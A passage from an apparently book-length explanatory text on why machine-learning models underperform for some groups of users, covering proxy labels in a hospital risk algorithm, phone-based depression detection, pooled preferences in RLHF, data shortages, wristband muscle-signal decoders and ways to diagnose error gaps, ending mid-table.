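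The program worked when judged by that label. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure and blood sugar. At the 97th percentile of risk, above which the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

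Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport, trust in doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. When they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

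An ordinary offline test cannot detect this, because the test set has the same label as the training set. Adding the group to the inputs, which helps with build alerts, would not fix it. The program did not use race, and a version that did could learn even more precisely that Black patients cost less when equally ill.

Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The program's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label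 that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Chronic conditions are not a perfect label either, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

The notification team could make the same mistake if it measured "acts on" by clicks. Suppose 60% of build alerts matter to support agents, but for two-thirds of those, the agents read the preview on the screen and call the customer without clicking. The log would record clicks on only 20% of build alerts, so the group-aware model would hide them from support teams. Measured against clicks, that model would be 80% accurate, and the group-blind model, which shows every alert, would be 20% accurate. Measured against what matters to the agents, the group-aware model would be 40% accurate and the group-blind model 60%, so a test based on clicks would rank the worse model for these users higher.

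### Detecting depression from phones

Research on detecting depression from phone data shows that a promising model can fail on a wider population, and that the reason can be hard to find. People with depression tend to move less and stay at home more, and a phone can record both. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to 57 students at a single university and to 5,262 people across the United States. Everybody used the same app, which asked about their mood up to three times a day and assessed them for depression after two weeks.

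The researchers turned each person's location records into 170 measures, such as the distance they travelled, the share of time they spent at home and how regular their days were. They trained three kinds of model to separate people with at least mild depression from those without it. They trained each model on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%, using 100 random splits.

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, measures how reliably a model ranks people with depression above people without it, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best model's AUROC was 0.82 for the students and 0.57 for the national sample.

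Müller and colleagues first checked whether the national model worked well for some groups and badly for others. They divided people by sex, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, and by pairs of these traits. The model performed poorly throughout, and its performance was unrelated to group size. Only rural users appeared repeatedly among the lowest scores.

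They then trained a separate model for each group of at least 50 people. The AUROCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.52, slightly worse than one model for everybody. Grouping people into 2 to 15 clusters by how they moved around did not help, nor did keeping only the people with the most location records.

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, studied why such models do badly in large samples. They followed 650 adults across the United States for 16 weeks, recording location and phone use and estimating sleep from when people unlocked their phones. Participants periodically filled in a standard depression questionnaire. With the data split by user, the best model had an AUROC of 0.55.

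Adler and colleagues suspected that the same behaviour meant different things in different groups. They give the example of a model that uses only mobility. If more mobility goes with depression in one group and with good health in another, the model will be wrong about one of them. To test this, they estimated how each behaviour related to depression within each group. In the table, a number below 1 means that people who show more of the behaviour are less likely to be depressed, and a number above 1 means they are more likely to be. For example, 0.46 means that one standard deviation more morning phone use goes with odds of depression 0.46 times as high.

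| Behaviour | Group with lower odds | Group with higher odds |
|---|---|---|
| More phone use in the morning | Aged 18–25: 0.46 | Aged 65–74: 1.82 |
| More regular daily movement | Employed: 0.85 | On disability: 1.55 |
| More regular daily movement | Family income $60,000–$99,999: 0.81 | Family income under $20,000: 1.35 |
| Time spread more evenly over places | Family income $60,000–$99,999: 0.71 | Family income under $20,000: 1.42 |
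| More time in transit | Insured: 0.86 | Uninsured: 1.38 |

The model learned the pattern in the larger groups, where more mobility goes with lower risk. Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for more stressful reasons, such as dealing with benefit offices, or may have had to go to work during the pandemic, when much of the data was collected. Some groups were also small, with only 22 participants aged 65 to 74 and 43 without insurance.

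A model can rank people wrongly across groups even when the relationship between its inputs and the outcome has the same direction in every group. In an invented example, Adler and colleagues describe a model that ranks people perfectly within each of two age groups but gives younger people systematically higher risk scores. Its AUROC is 1.00 in each group but 0.75 overall, because some healthy young people rank above older people who are depressed.

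### Conflicting groups, missing information or an optimistic first study

The reversals in the table show that groups conflict, but conflict probably isn't the main reason for the poor scores. If it were, a separate model for each group should have done much better than one model for everybody, and in Müller's study it did not. The reversals are also modest. If a behaviour follows a bell curve with the same spread in depressed and healthy people, odds that rise by 35% per standard deviation correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.58, even for a model that knows the group. Combining several behaviours could do better, but Müller's separate models had 170 measures to combine and still did not do much better than the single model.

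The conflict explanation could still hold if age and income are the wrong way to group people, and there is some support for this. *PULSE* (2026) cites work on students' moods in which models for single countries did better than one model for all of them. The relevant group may even be a single person. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) trained one model per patient for 11 people with recurrent depression and tested it on later weeks. For 8 of the 11, the simpler type of model beat always predicting the patient's own average. The sensors that helped differed from patient to patient. But the smallest improvement was 0.05 points on a 20-point scale, and Adler and colleagues found that a personalised model can look better than it is. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.68, while repeating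 each person's first questionnaire result reached more than 0.80.

Missing information explains more of the evidence. As Müller and colleagues point out, a phone that stays at home all day may belong to someone who is severely depressed, has the flu, works from home or is looking after children. Location data cannot distinguish these cases, and grouping people by age or income does not supply the missing information. Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, also found little evidence of strong links between phone use and well-being in more than 10,000 adults. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026), another large study, reports that phone data only modestly improved predictions based on a person's earlier symptoms.

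On this account, the students' result is an exception that still needs explaining. Müller and colleagues suggest that because students at one university share a timetable and rules, a departure from the usual pattern is more informative. That is plausible, but being young is not enough to produce the effect, since the national sample included about 3,200 people aged 18 to 25 and no group's own model scored above 0.65.

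The other possibility is that 0.82 was too high to begin with. Müller and colleagues give a margin of 0.03, but they got it by splitting the same 57 students in different ways. By a standard formula, the margin for a new sample of 57 would be about 0.11 if half of them were depressed, so the true figure could be near 0.71. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a true figure as low as 0.57. But 0.82 was also the best of 12 results, from three kinds of model and four sets of inputs, and choosing the best of several results inflates it, as Alve's simulations showed. Adding step counts and demographic data to the location measures lowered the figure to 0.72.

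Small samples have misled researchers elsewhere in psychiatry. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* describes an experiment on diagnosing depression from brain scans, in which accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% with test sets of 20 people and from 51% to 79% with 100. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports inflated scores in small test sets even for dummy models that ignored their inputs. According to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026), studies that use phone sensors have a median of about 60 participants, and only 2% of them test their models on outside data. Small samples and the lack of outside testing probably help explain why published results look much better than results from large samples. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (2026) reports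 a pooled AUROC of 0.96 across published studies of wearable devices, which may measure more than phones do.

Missing information is the best explanation for the poor results in large samples, and conflict between groups made them somewhat worse. The students' high score was probably partly real and partly luck, but 57 people are too few to tell how much was luck. Müller's model would need a test at a second university. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* (2026) describes a larger dataset, with up to 12 months of iPhone and Apple Watch data from more than 4,000 people, but its first results cover recruitment, engagement and symptoms over time, not prediction.

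### AI assistants and people who want different answers

The noise floor also limits AI assistants when users disagree about what a good answer is. Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people pick, and the developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores *r* of answers A and B to people's choices:

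chance that a person picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

The formula has no term for the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the formula assumes one preference mechanism for everybody, and that ignoring real differences between people can bias the scores.

The figures from the build-alert example also apply to an assistant trained on people's ratings. Suppose 60% of the raters belong to a group that picks the short answer over the long one 90% of the time, and the other 40% belong to a group that picks it 20% of the time. Pooled, the short answer wins 62% of the comparisons, and its score is 0.49 higher. An assistant trained to get high scores will learn to give everybody the short answer, which goes against 38% of the judgements. If the assistant knew each user's group, that figure would be 14%. Users can reveal their preference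 by asking for a longer answer, so the limit applies most strongly to what they don't think to ask for.

Such disagreement is common. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context. It also cites evidence that a model's behavior depends on the choice of raters and how developers handle disagreements among them.

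Pooling preferences hides disagreement as well as averaging it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. This is true when developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes as standard. If they keep every vote, an even split produces two nearly equal scores. But the scores still cannot distinguish two groups with strong opposite views from a population in which everybody is close to indifferent, because either could produce a 62% win rate. Some reward models therefore produce a variance along with each score, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that different combinations of scores and variances can predict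 exactly the same choices, so the variance is hard to interpret.

Asking raters for marks instead of a choice between answers creates the proxy-label problem, because one rater may give 70 out of 100 as high praise and another as faint praise. *PEBS* (2026) finds that a model trained on pooled marks fits an average rater who matches no actual person, and that it can be less accurate for individual raters even when its overall accuracy is high.

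Better statistics cannot settle whose preferences should win when an assistant has to give everyone the same answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) draws on voting theory, in which mathematicians have proved that no rule for combining preferences has every desirable property. Developers can avoid the choice by training a separate reward model for each group of users, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that this usually requires stable groups, whereas people's preferences shift and it may be unclear which group they belong to.

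Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that some studies find an advantage in modelling each user separately, while others find that models without personalisation often do as well or better. Kang describes each user's taste as a set of weights on a shared set of qualities, such as brevity or warmth, and proves that a system can learn individual tastes efficiently only if the users' weights together cover every quality that could change the best answer. That requires preference data from many different people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* puts the largest collections at hundreds of thousands of judgements, a tiny fraction of what it would take to cover billions of users.

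## When there is too little data from some users

The support teams' 70% may have nothing to do with conflicting answers or missing inputs. Only ten support agents took part in the pilot, and a model can miss a learnable pattern if it has seen too few examples of it. More data will fix a shortage, as long as the new data supply what was missing. Shortages take several forms:

- A group supplied few examples. Software teams supplied nine times as many notifications as support teams, so the model mostly learned what matters to software teams.
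- A group supplied many examples, but from few people. If the ten support agents labelled 1,000 notifications each, the team would have 10,000 examples and would still know the habits of only ten agents.
- The event is rare. If one notification in 200 is a security alert, the whole pilot contains about five, and there is a 61% chance that support's 100 notifications contain none.
- The user is new. Some useful inputs, such as how often the recipient opened earlier messages from the same sender, are blank on a person's first day.

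### Why a thousand records from ten people are worth less

Training data lose value in the same way as test cases when they come from few people. Suppose a model has to estimate how often build alerts matter to support agents. If *N* people supply *T* records each, the variance of the estimate (a standard measure of uncertainty) is

variance = *A*/*N* + *B*/(*N* × *T*)

Here *A* measures how much people differ, and *B* measures how much one person's records vary. More records per person shrink only the part that contains *B*. At the intraclass correlation of 0.2 that the team assumed for its test set, *A* is 0.2 and *B* is 0.8, on a scale where a single record has a variance of 1. A thousand records from ten people then give a variance of 0.2/10 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.0208, while one record from each of a thousand people gives 0.001. The thousand records from ten people are therefore about as precise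 as one record from each of 48 people.

Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, derived an expression of this form for brain scans and checked it against data. They predicted people's scores on mental tests from scans of brain activity, and measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. With 200 people and 14-minute scans, the correlation was 0.33. Scanning 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45, but making the scans 4.1 times as long raised it only to 0.40. The number of people and the scan length were nearly interchangeable for scans of up to about 20 minutes, but for longer scans the number of people mattered more.

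Studies of movement sensors, such as those in smartwatches, disagree about how much the number of people matters. In *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition* (2025), a model's error fell as a power of the amount of training data, and the exponent was roughly three times larger when the extra data came from new users than when it came from more hours per user. But *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, for the same total number of hours, fewer people with more hours each gave similar results. A possible reason is that one person's extra hours contain new activities. The two findings could both be true if each person in the 2024 study supplied too little data for the differences between people to dominate, as with Ooi's short scans. The 2024 study still recommends increasing both the number of people and the hours per person, and *Inertia-1* (2026) found that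 both helped a model predict diseases such as osteoporosis from movement data.

Recruiting a new person usually costs more than collecting another record from someone who has already agreed to take part. Ooi and colleagues found that 30-minute scans were on average 22% cheaper than 10-minute scans once they counted the cost of recruitment. The notification team can make the same kind of calculation. Suppose that it takes 25 minutes of staff time to recruit and set up a support agent, and a quarter of a minute to label a notification. With about 1,000 minutes to spend, the team could have:

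| Agents | Notifications each | Total labelled | Worth this many independent notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 33 | 20 | 660 | 138 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 |

At these costs, about 20 notifications per agent is the best choice. The largest pile of labels is not the most useful one.

### Learning for twenty groups at once

Pooling data lets a small group benefit from what the model learns about everybody else. Theorists have worked out how much data this can save. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, summarise the earlier results and add a new one for noisy labels. The results use three quantities:

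- *k* is the number of groups.
- *d* is the complexity of the class of models that the team chooses from. Its formal name is the VC dimension, and it is the largest number of cases that models of this kind can label in every possible way. For a rule that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, *d* is the number of inputs plus one.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the excess error that the team will tolerate. If *ε* is 0.05, the model may do up to 5 percentage points worse in a group than the benchmark, which is usually the best rule in the class.

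Suppose the notification team has 20 groups of users and a weighted-sum model with 49 inputs, so *k* is 20 and *d* is 50. The team sets *ε* at 0.05. The table gives the total number of training examples across all groups. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the totals are useful only for comparison with one another.

| Labels | Method | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
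| Clean | Pool the groups | (*d* + *k*)/*ε* | 1,400 |
| Noisy | Pool the groups | *d*/*ε* + *k* × min(1/*ε*², *d*/*ε*) | 9,000 |
| Clean or noisy | Learn each group alone | *dk*/*ε* | 20,000 |
| No assumption | Pool the groups | (*d* + *k*)/*ε*² | 28,000 |
| No assumption | Learn each group alone | *dk*/*ε*² | 400,000 |

"Clean" means that some rule in the class gets every case right. "Noisy" means that one rule in the class is the best possible for all the groups, but labels differ from its predictions at random, less than half the time for any given input. The notification labels are noisy at best, because no rule can predict all of them correctly.

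With clean labels, 20 groups cost only 400 examples more than one group. With noisy labels they cost 8,000 more, and the reason lies in how the pooled method works:

1. Mix examples from all the groups in equal shares and train one rule on the mixture.
2. Check the rule on fresh examples from each group. If its excess error is small on average, it can be more than twice that average in at most half of the groups.
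3. Keep the rule for the groups where it does well, and start again with the others. Twenty groups take at most five rounds.

If the labels are clean, a good rule makes almost no mistakes, so about 1/*ε* = 20 cases from a group will usually expose a rule that is wrong 5% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are unpredictable, the team has to tell a good rule, with an error of 25%, from a bad one, with an error of 30%. Chance typically moves the measured error by about 10 points on 20 cases, but by only about 2 points on 1/*ε*² = 400 cases, which is small enough to see the difference. Checking twenty groups with 400 cases each takes 8,000 cases, compared with 1,000 examples for learning the rule itself.

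Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this. In their proof, every group follows the same simple rule, except that one may depart from it on a small share of its inputs. If that group isn't identified in advance, the learning algorithm has to search all of them.

The only way to avoid the check is to train a separate rule for a group on about *d*/*ε* examples and use it as a benchmark, which is why the formula contains a "min". This takes fewer examples when *d* is below 1/*ε*, and pooling then saves nothing in the worst case. With *d* at 10, for example, the formula gives 4,200 examples for pooling and 4,000 for learning each group alone.

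The notification team has a harder version of the problem because it doesn't know each group's noise floor, so it can't tell in advance whether 25% is a good score for night-shift support. Hanashiro and colleagues show that matching the unknown best score in every group requires at least another *k*√*d*/*ε* examples, about 2,800 here.

### What the bounds do not tell a team

None of these totals is a recruitment target. They leave out constants and describe the worst case, while real groups usually have more in common than the ones theorists construct. The proof that the noisy-label requirement is unavoidable applies only when *d* and 1/*ε* are both at least 40 million, far beyond the values in the example. For large neural networks, *d* is so high that the formulas give totals much larger than the number of examples needed in practice.

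The noisy-label result also assumes that one rule is best for every group. That is untrue of build alerts, which software teams act on and support teams ignore. *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions* (Deng and Qiao, 2024), cited by Hanashiro and colleagues, covers groups that follow different rules. If the groups share *m* rules between them and the labels are nearly clean, the number of examples needed is about (*md* + *k*)/*ε*. Two rules would need 2,400 examples instead of 1,400. If each of the 20 groups had its own rule, the total would be 20,400, and pooling would be pointless. The noisy-label result also allows a different model for each group. Nobody has yet established whether the same figures hold for a team that must ship a single model to everyone.

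The formulas treat examples from a group as independent draws, so they count ten notifications from one agent as ten, although these carry less information than ten independent examples. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) counts sources of data instead. A "domain" in the paper is any source with its own distribution, such as a hospital, so it can also be a person. A learner gets data from a random sample of domains and must produce one rule that works on nearly all the others without further training. A company needs such a rule for customers who join after launch.

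Dwork and colleagues assume that some rule in the class has reasonably low error, say below 30%, in every domain. They prove that the number of domains a learner must sample depends on a quantity that is at most about *d* × log(1/*α*), where *α* is the gap between the error the team will accept and the lowest error that a single rule can guarantee everywhere. The number can be much smaller if the domains are alike. They require the rule to work in almost every domain, which is stricter than requiring a good average.

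### Muscle signals at the wrist

Moving a finger makes muscles in the forearm produce small electrical signals that electrodes on the skin can pick up. Engineers have long wanted to use these signals to control artificial hands and computers, but programs that decode them usually work well for the person who supplied the training data and badly for anyone else. *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition* (Kyranou, Vijayakumar and Erden, 2018), a review of research on artificial hands, describes an experiment in which accuracy was above 95% on the same person. On a new person, it was 51.69% when the arm was still and 54.04% when it moved freely.

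Later experiments on small groups show the same gap. In *Influence of electrode placement on the recognition of different gesture categories*, accuracy was 98.6% when training and testing used the same person and about 75% on new people. In *Electromyographic typing gesture classification dataset for neurotechnological human-machine interfaces*, Eby, Beutel and colleagues (2025) recorded 19 people typing and trained a separate model on each person to tell which of 27 keys they had pressed. These models were right 87.4% of the time within a recording session, 15.2% on a new person and 13.7% on the same person on another day. Many records from one day can therefore be as narrow a sample as many records from one person. A single model trained on all 19 people was right only 53.3% of the time within a session.

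*Latent Factors Limiting the Performance of sEMG-Interfaces* (Lobov, Krilova and colleagues, 2018) notes that average accuracy for simple movements is often 93% to 96%, but that accuracy can differ by up to 70% between users. In its own tests on 37 people, the main factors affecting accuracy were body fat and how well a person's muscles worked together. A researcher with these results could reasonably have concluded that no single model would work for everyone.

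*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a Meta project that tested this with a wristband and far more people. The team first took 100 participants who had each recorded at least five sessions of nine gestures, such as pinches and thumb swipes, and trained a separate model for each person on two, three or four sessions. More sessions made a model much better for its own person but only slightly better for anyone else. For 98% of participants, their own model beat all 99 others. The participants did not fall into obvious clusters, so training one model for each of a few types of person would not have solved the problem.

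The project then trained shared models on many people and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the error in recognising the nine gestures and in reading letters that people wrote with an imaginary pen. The figures are approximate because they come from curves that Kaifosh and Reardon fitted to their measurements.

| People in the training data | Handwriting: characters wrong | Gestures: misclassified |
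|---|---|---|
| Smallest set (25 for handwriting, 40 for gestures) | 45% | 20% |
| 100 | 28% | 16% |
| 400 | 18% | 12% |
| 1,600 | 12% | 9% |
| Largest set (6,527 for handwriting, 4,800 for gestures) | 8% | 8% |

The handwriting curve is

error = 2.1 + 26.1 × *N*^−0.36

where *N* is the number of people in hundreds and the error is in per cent. The 2.1 is an estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited people. Some of it may come from the participants, since a check of some recordings suggested that they wrote about 2% of the requested characters wrongly. Halving the rest of the error takes about seven times as many people. The third task, which tracked the angle of the wrist, hardly depended on numbers. Its fitted error fell only from about 11 to 10 degrees per second between 20 and 130 people.

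When trained on data from 25 people, more than many earlier studies had, the handwriting model got nearly half the characters wrong. A team that stopped there could have decided that the task was impossible, when the problem was too few people. The comparison with earlier studies isn't exact, because Meta also had better sensors and larger models. But the sensors and the training method were the same in every row of the table, so the fall in error within each column is due to the additional people.

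Kaifosh and Reardon also looked inside the gesture model to see how it handled differences between people. In the early layers, the signals from different wearers looked different. In deeper layers, the gesture explained more of the variation, and the wearer's identity and the band's position explained little. A model can only learn to discount such differences if it has seen many examples of them, so the researchers recruited people of varied build, made the band in four sizes and had participants take it off and reposition it between sessions. They dealt with rare events by asking participants to perform each gesture on cue. About a third of the gesture data was other movements, such as typing or snapping the fingers, so that the model would also learn when not to respond.

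Training on more people does not always help, as Müller's depression models showed. The muscle signals had a decisive advantage over location records. A model trained on one person's own muscle data worked for that person, so the signal contained the necessary information.

### How the wristband did in use

Kyranou and colleagues warn that better offline accuracy does not necessarily make an artificial hand easier to control. Meta therefore also tested its models live, on people who had not used such a decoder for the task before. There were 17 people for wrist control, 24 for gestures and 20 for handwriting, and all of them completed every trial. They were slower than people using ordinary devices:

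| Task | Wristband (median) | Comparison (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to a target | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a laptop trackpad |
| Gestures | 0.88 per second | 1.45 per second with a game controller |
| Writing | 20.9 words per minute | 25.1 words per minute by hand on a surface, without a pen |

These people were new to the model, but a supervisor coached about 80% of the handwriting participants at the start, mostly because they wrote slowly, one character at a time, which the model did not always recognise. In the other two tasks, 20% to 25% needed coaching. Some participants were also coached during the scored trials for gestures and handwriting, so the results may be somewhat better than a customer would get without help.

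The shared handwriting model improved further when it was personalised by continuing its training on data from the person who would use it. Kaifosh and Reardon tried this on 40 new people. With 20 minutes of each person's data, the median error fell by 16%, even for a model already trained on 6,400 others. Personalisation mainly helped people for whom the shared model worked badly. Personalising a model to one person usually made it worse for everyone else.

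A person's own data help most when few other people have contributed. For the model trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of data from the new user helped as much as 14,000 minutes from others. Collecting that much from others would mean recruiting about 180 more people, at the average of 76 minutes each. For the model trained on 200 people, 14,000 minutes from others helped only as much as about one minute from the new user. The notification team is in a similar position with its ten support agents, so a new agent's own labels could be unusually valuable. But a new agent has no labels on the first day, so the shared model has to work without them.

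A dataset with thousands of participants can still lack data from some groups of users. The wristband's training data came from able-bodied people, and Kaifosh and Reardon say it is unclear whether the models will work for people with muscle weakness or reduced mobility, although early work looks promising. There may still be almost no relevant training data for those users.

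## Finding out which problem a weak group has

The support teams' 70% could come from too few examples, missing inputs, answers that differ between groups, a model too simple for the task, or unreliable labels. The notification team can narrow this down in the following order:

1. Compare support teams with software teams, and split the difference in error into a change of mix and a change of relationship.
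2. Retrain on smaller amounts of support data to see whether the error is still falling.
3. If it has levelled off, try a more flexible type of model on the same data.
4. Ask some recipients to label the same notifications again.
5. Look up a promising new input by hand for a few cases and see whether it helps.

Before starting, the team should check that every input means the same thing in both groups. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points at a second hospital. The number of emergency department visits best explained the fall, but the two hospitals extracted this number differently. Once the researchers corrected this, the change of mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

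### Splitting the difference in error

The notification model's error is 8% for software teams and 30% for support teams, a difference of 22 points. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide such a difference by concentrating on the cases that both groups receive:

1. Measure the model's error in each group.
2. Mix equal numbers of cases from both groups and train a second model to guess, from the inputs alone, which group each case came from.
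3. Weight each software case by the estimated chance that it came from support, and each support case by the estimated chance that it came from software. Cases that either group might receive then count most.
4. Recalculate the original model's error in each group with these weights.

After the weighting, the two groups contain the same kinds of case, so any remaining difference in error comes from a change of relationship.

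Suppose the model's only input is the kind of notification, which is either a mention of the recipient or a ticket update. Mentions make up 80% of notifications for software teams and 20% for support teams. With these proportions, the weighting makes the two kinds count equally. The model's error on mentions is 5% for software teams and 10% for support teams. On ticket updates, it is 20% for software teams and 35% for support teams.

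| Cases | Error | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Software, as received | 8% | |
| Software, weighted | 12.5% | +4.5 (mix) |
| Support, weighted | 22.5% | +10 (relationship) |
| Support, as received | 30% | +7.5 (mix) |

The different mix of notifications accounts for 12 of the 22 points, because ticket updates are harder for the model and support teams receive more of them. The other 10 points arise because the same kind of notification calls for different answers in the two groups. The method splits the mix effect into two figures, one for hard cases that the training data contained and one for cases that were rare or absent there. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two can be arbitrary.

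They tested the method on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method attributed 6.29 points of the drop to a change of relationship, and 0.78 and 1.35 points to the change of mix. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In a second test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to all ages. The method attributed 17.21 points to unfamiliar cases and almost nothing to a change of relationship. Both diagnoses were correct, although the researchers had built the problems themselves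 and knew what to expect.

The method needs labelled cases from both groups, including some that are similar across the groups. If the notification team gave the second model the recipient's team as an input, that model could separate the groups perfectly, leaving no similar cases to compare. The notification team also has very little data. The standard errors in the Maryland example were about one point, but the error for support teams has a margin of about 15 points, so the notification team could not tell a 10-point change in the relationship between inputs and labels from no change.

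### How often the relationship changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to census and traffic records in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. In 87.2% of the 169 cases where a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy in a new setting, usually a different state or city, a change of relationship accounted for more than half of the loss. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 80%. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the same study revised in 2025, covers eight datasets instead of five and also finds that changes of relationship are the most common kind of shift.

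Liu and colleagues suspect missing inputs are the reason, because a census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. They expect the problem to be rarer with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a model needs. It may also be rarer between groups within one population. In five widely used benchmarks, a model trained on the largest demographic group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group. In a comparison of New York in 2010 and 2017, a change in the relationship accounted for only 13% of the loss. The notification team should therefore test for a changed relationship instead of assuming one. They have some reason to suspect one, because job roles affect which notifications matter and the model has few inputs that describe those roles.

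An average drop in accuracy can also hide which people are most affected. Singh and colleagues trained a model in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, and its accuracy fell by 13.7 points in Louisiana. Their method searches for a subgroup with an unacceptably large drop, checks the drop on data not used in the search, and then looks for inputs that could explain it. It found a subgroup, about half of the people in Louisiana, for whom accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points because the relationship between the inputs and insurance coverage had changed. Demographic inputs could explain the drop.

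Such searches need a lot of data. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each setting, the method detected a subgroup with a changed relationship in only 56% of trials. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also divides a drop in performance among individual inputs, but Singh and colleagues consider the datasets it requires unrealistically large. With 100 support notifications, the team can test one or two suspicions, such as one about build alerts, but cannot search for unknown subgroups.

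### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error within a group into three parts:

- Noise is another name for the noise floor.
- Bias is the error that arises when a model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, differs from the best one.
- Variance is the error that arises because the model's predictions change from one training set to another.

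In the earlier example, seven in ten notifications with the same input matter, so the best prediction, "matters", is wrong 30% of the time. If we train the model on many different samples of support data and 80% of the resulting models predict "matters" for this input, their typical prediction is the best one, so there is no bias. The other 20% of the models are wrong 70% of the time, so the average error is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38%. Noise accounts for 30 of those points and variance for the other 8.

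If 80% of the models had predicted "does not matter", the typical prediction would be wrong, and the average error would be 62%. Variance lowers the error in this case, because if all the models had made the wrong prediction, the error would be 70%. The formula that Chen and colleagues use therefore subtracts variance wherever the typical prediction is not the best one.

More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new input variables reduce noise. If the lowest achievable error differs between two groups, a model can have the same error in both only by doing worse than it could in at least one.

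A team can estimate variance by retraining the model on random resamples of its data and counting how often the predictions change. Noise and bias are harder to estimate, so Chen and colleagues fit a learning curve to each group:

error = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

The wristband's handwriting curve had the same form. Here *n* is the number of training examples from the group, *α* sets the size of the part of the error that shrinks as *n* grows, and *β* sets how quickly it shrinks. The floor, *δ*, combines the noise with any bias that more data cannot remove.

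Researchers used the formula to forecast a model's accuracy before anyone used it to compare groups. Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2018) describe that earlier work in *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications*, and note that nobody can separate noise from bias by looking at a single model. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing two types of model gets around this, because the noise is the same for both. Once the team has allowed for variance, any difference in error must come from bias. If a more flexible model's error levels off at 15% and the present model's levels off at 28%, at least 13 points of the present model's remaining error are bias.

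### Three examples of the diagnosis

Chen and colleagues trained a model on 32,561 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. It missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men who did. This gap shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, but their fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The false-alarm rate was about 8 points higher for men, and the curves suggest that more data would not change that gap.

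To find out whether noise was responsible, they estimated the noise floor with three methods:

| Method | Noise floor for men | Noise floor for women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | At most 29% | At most 13% |

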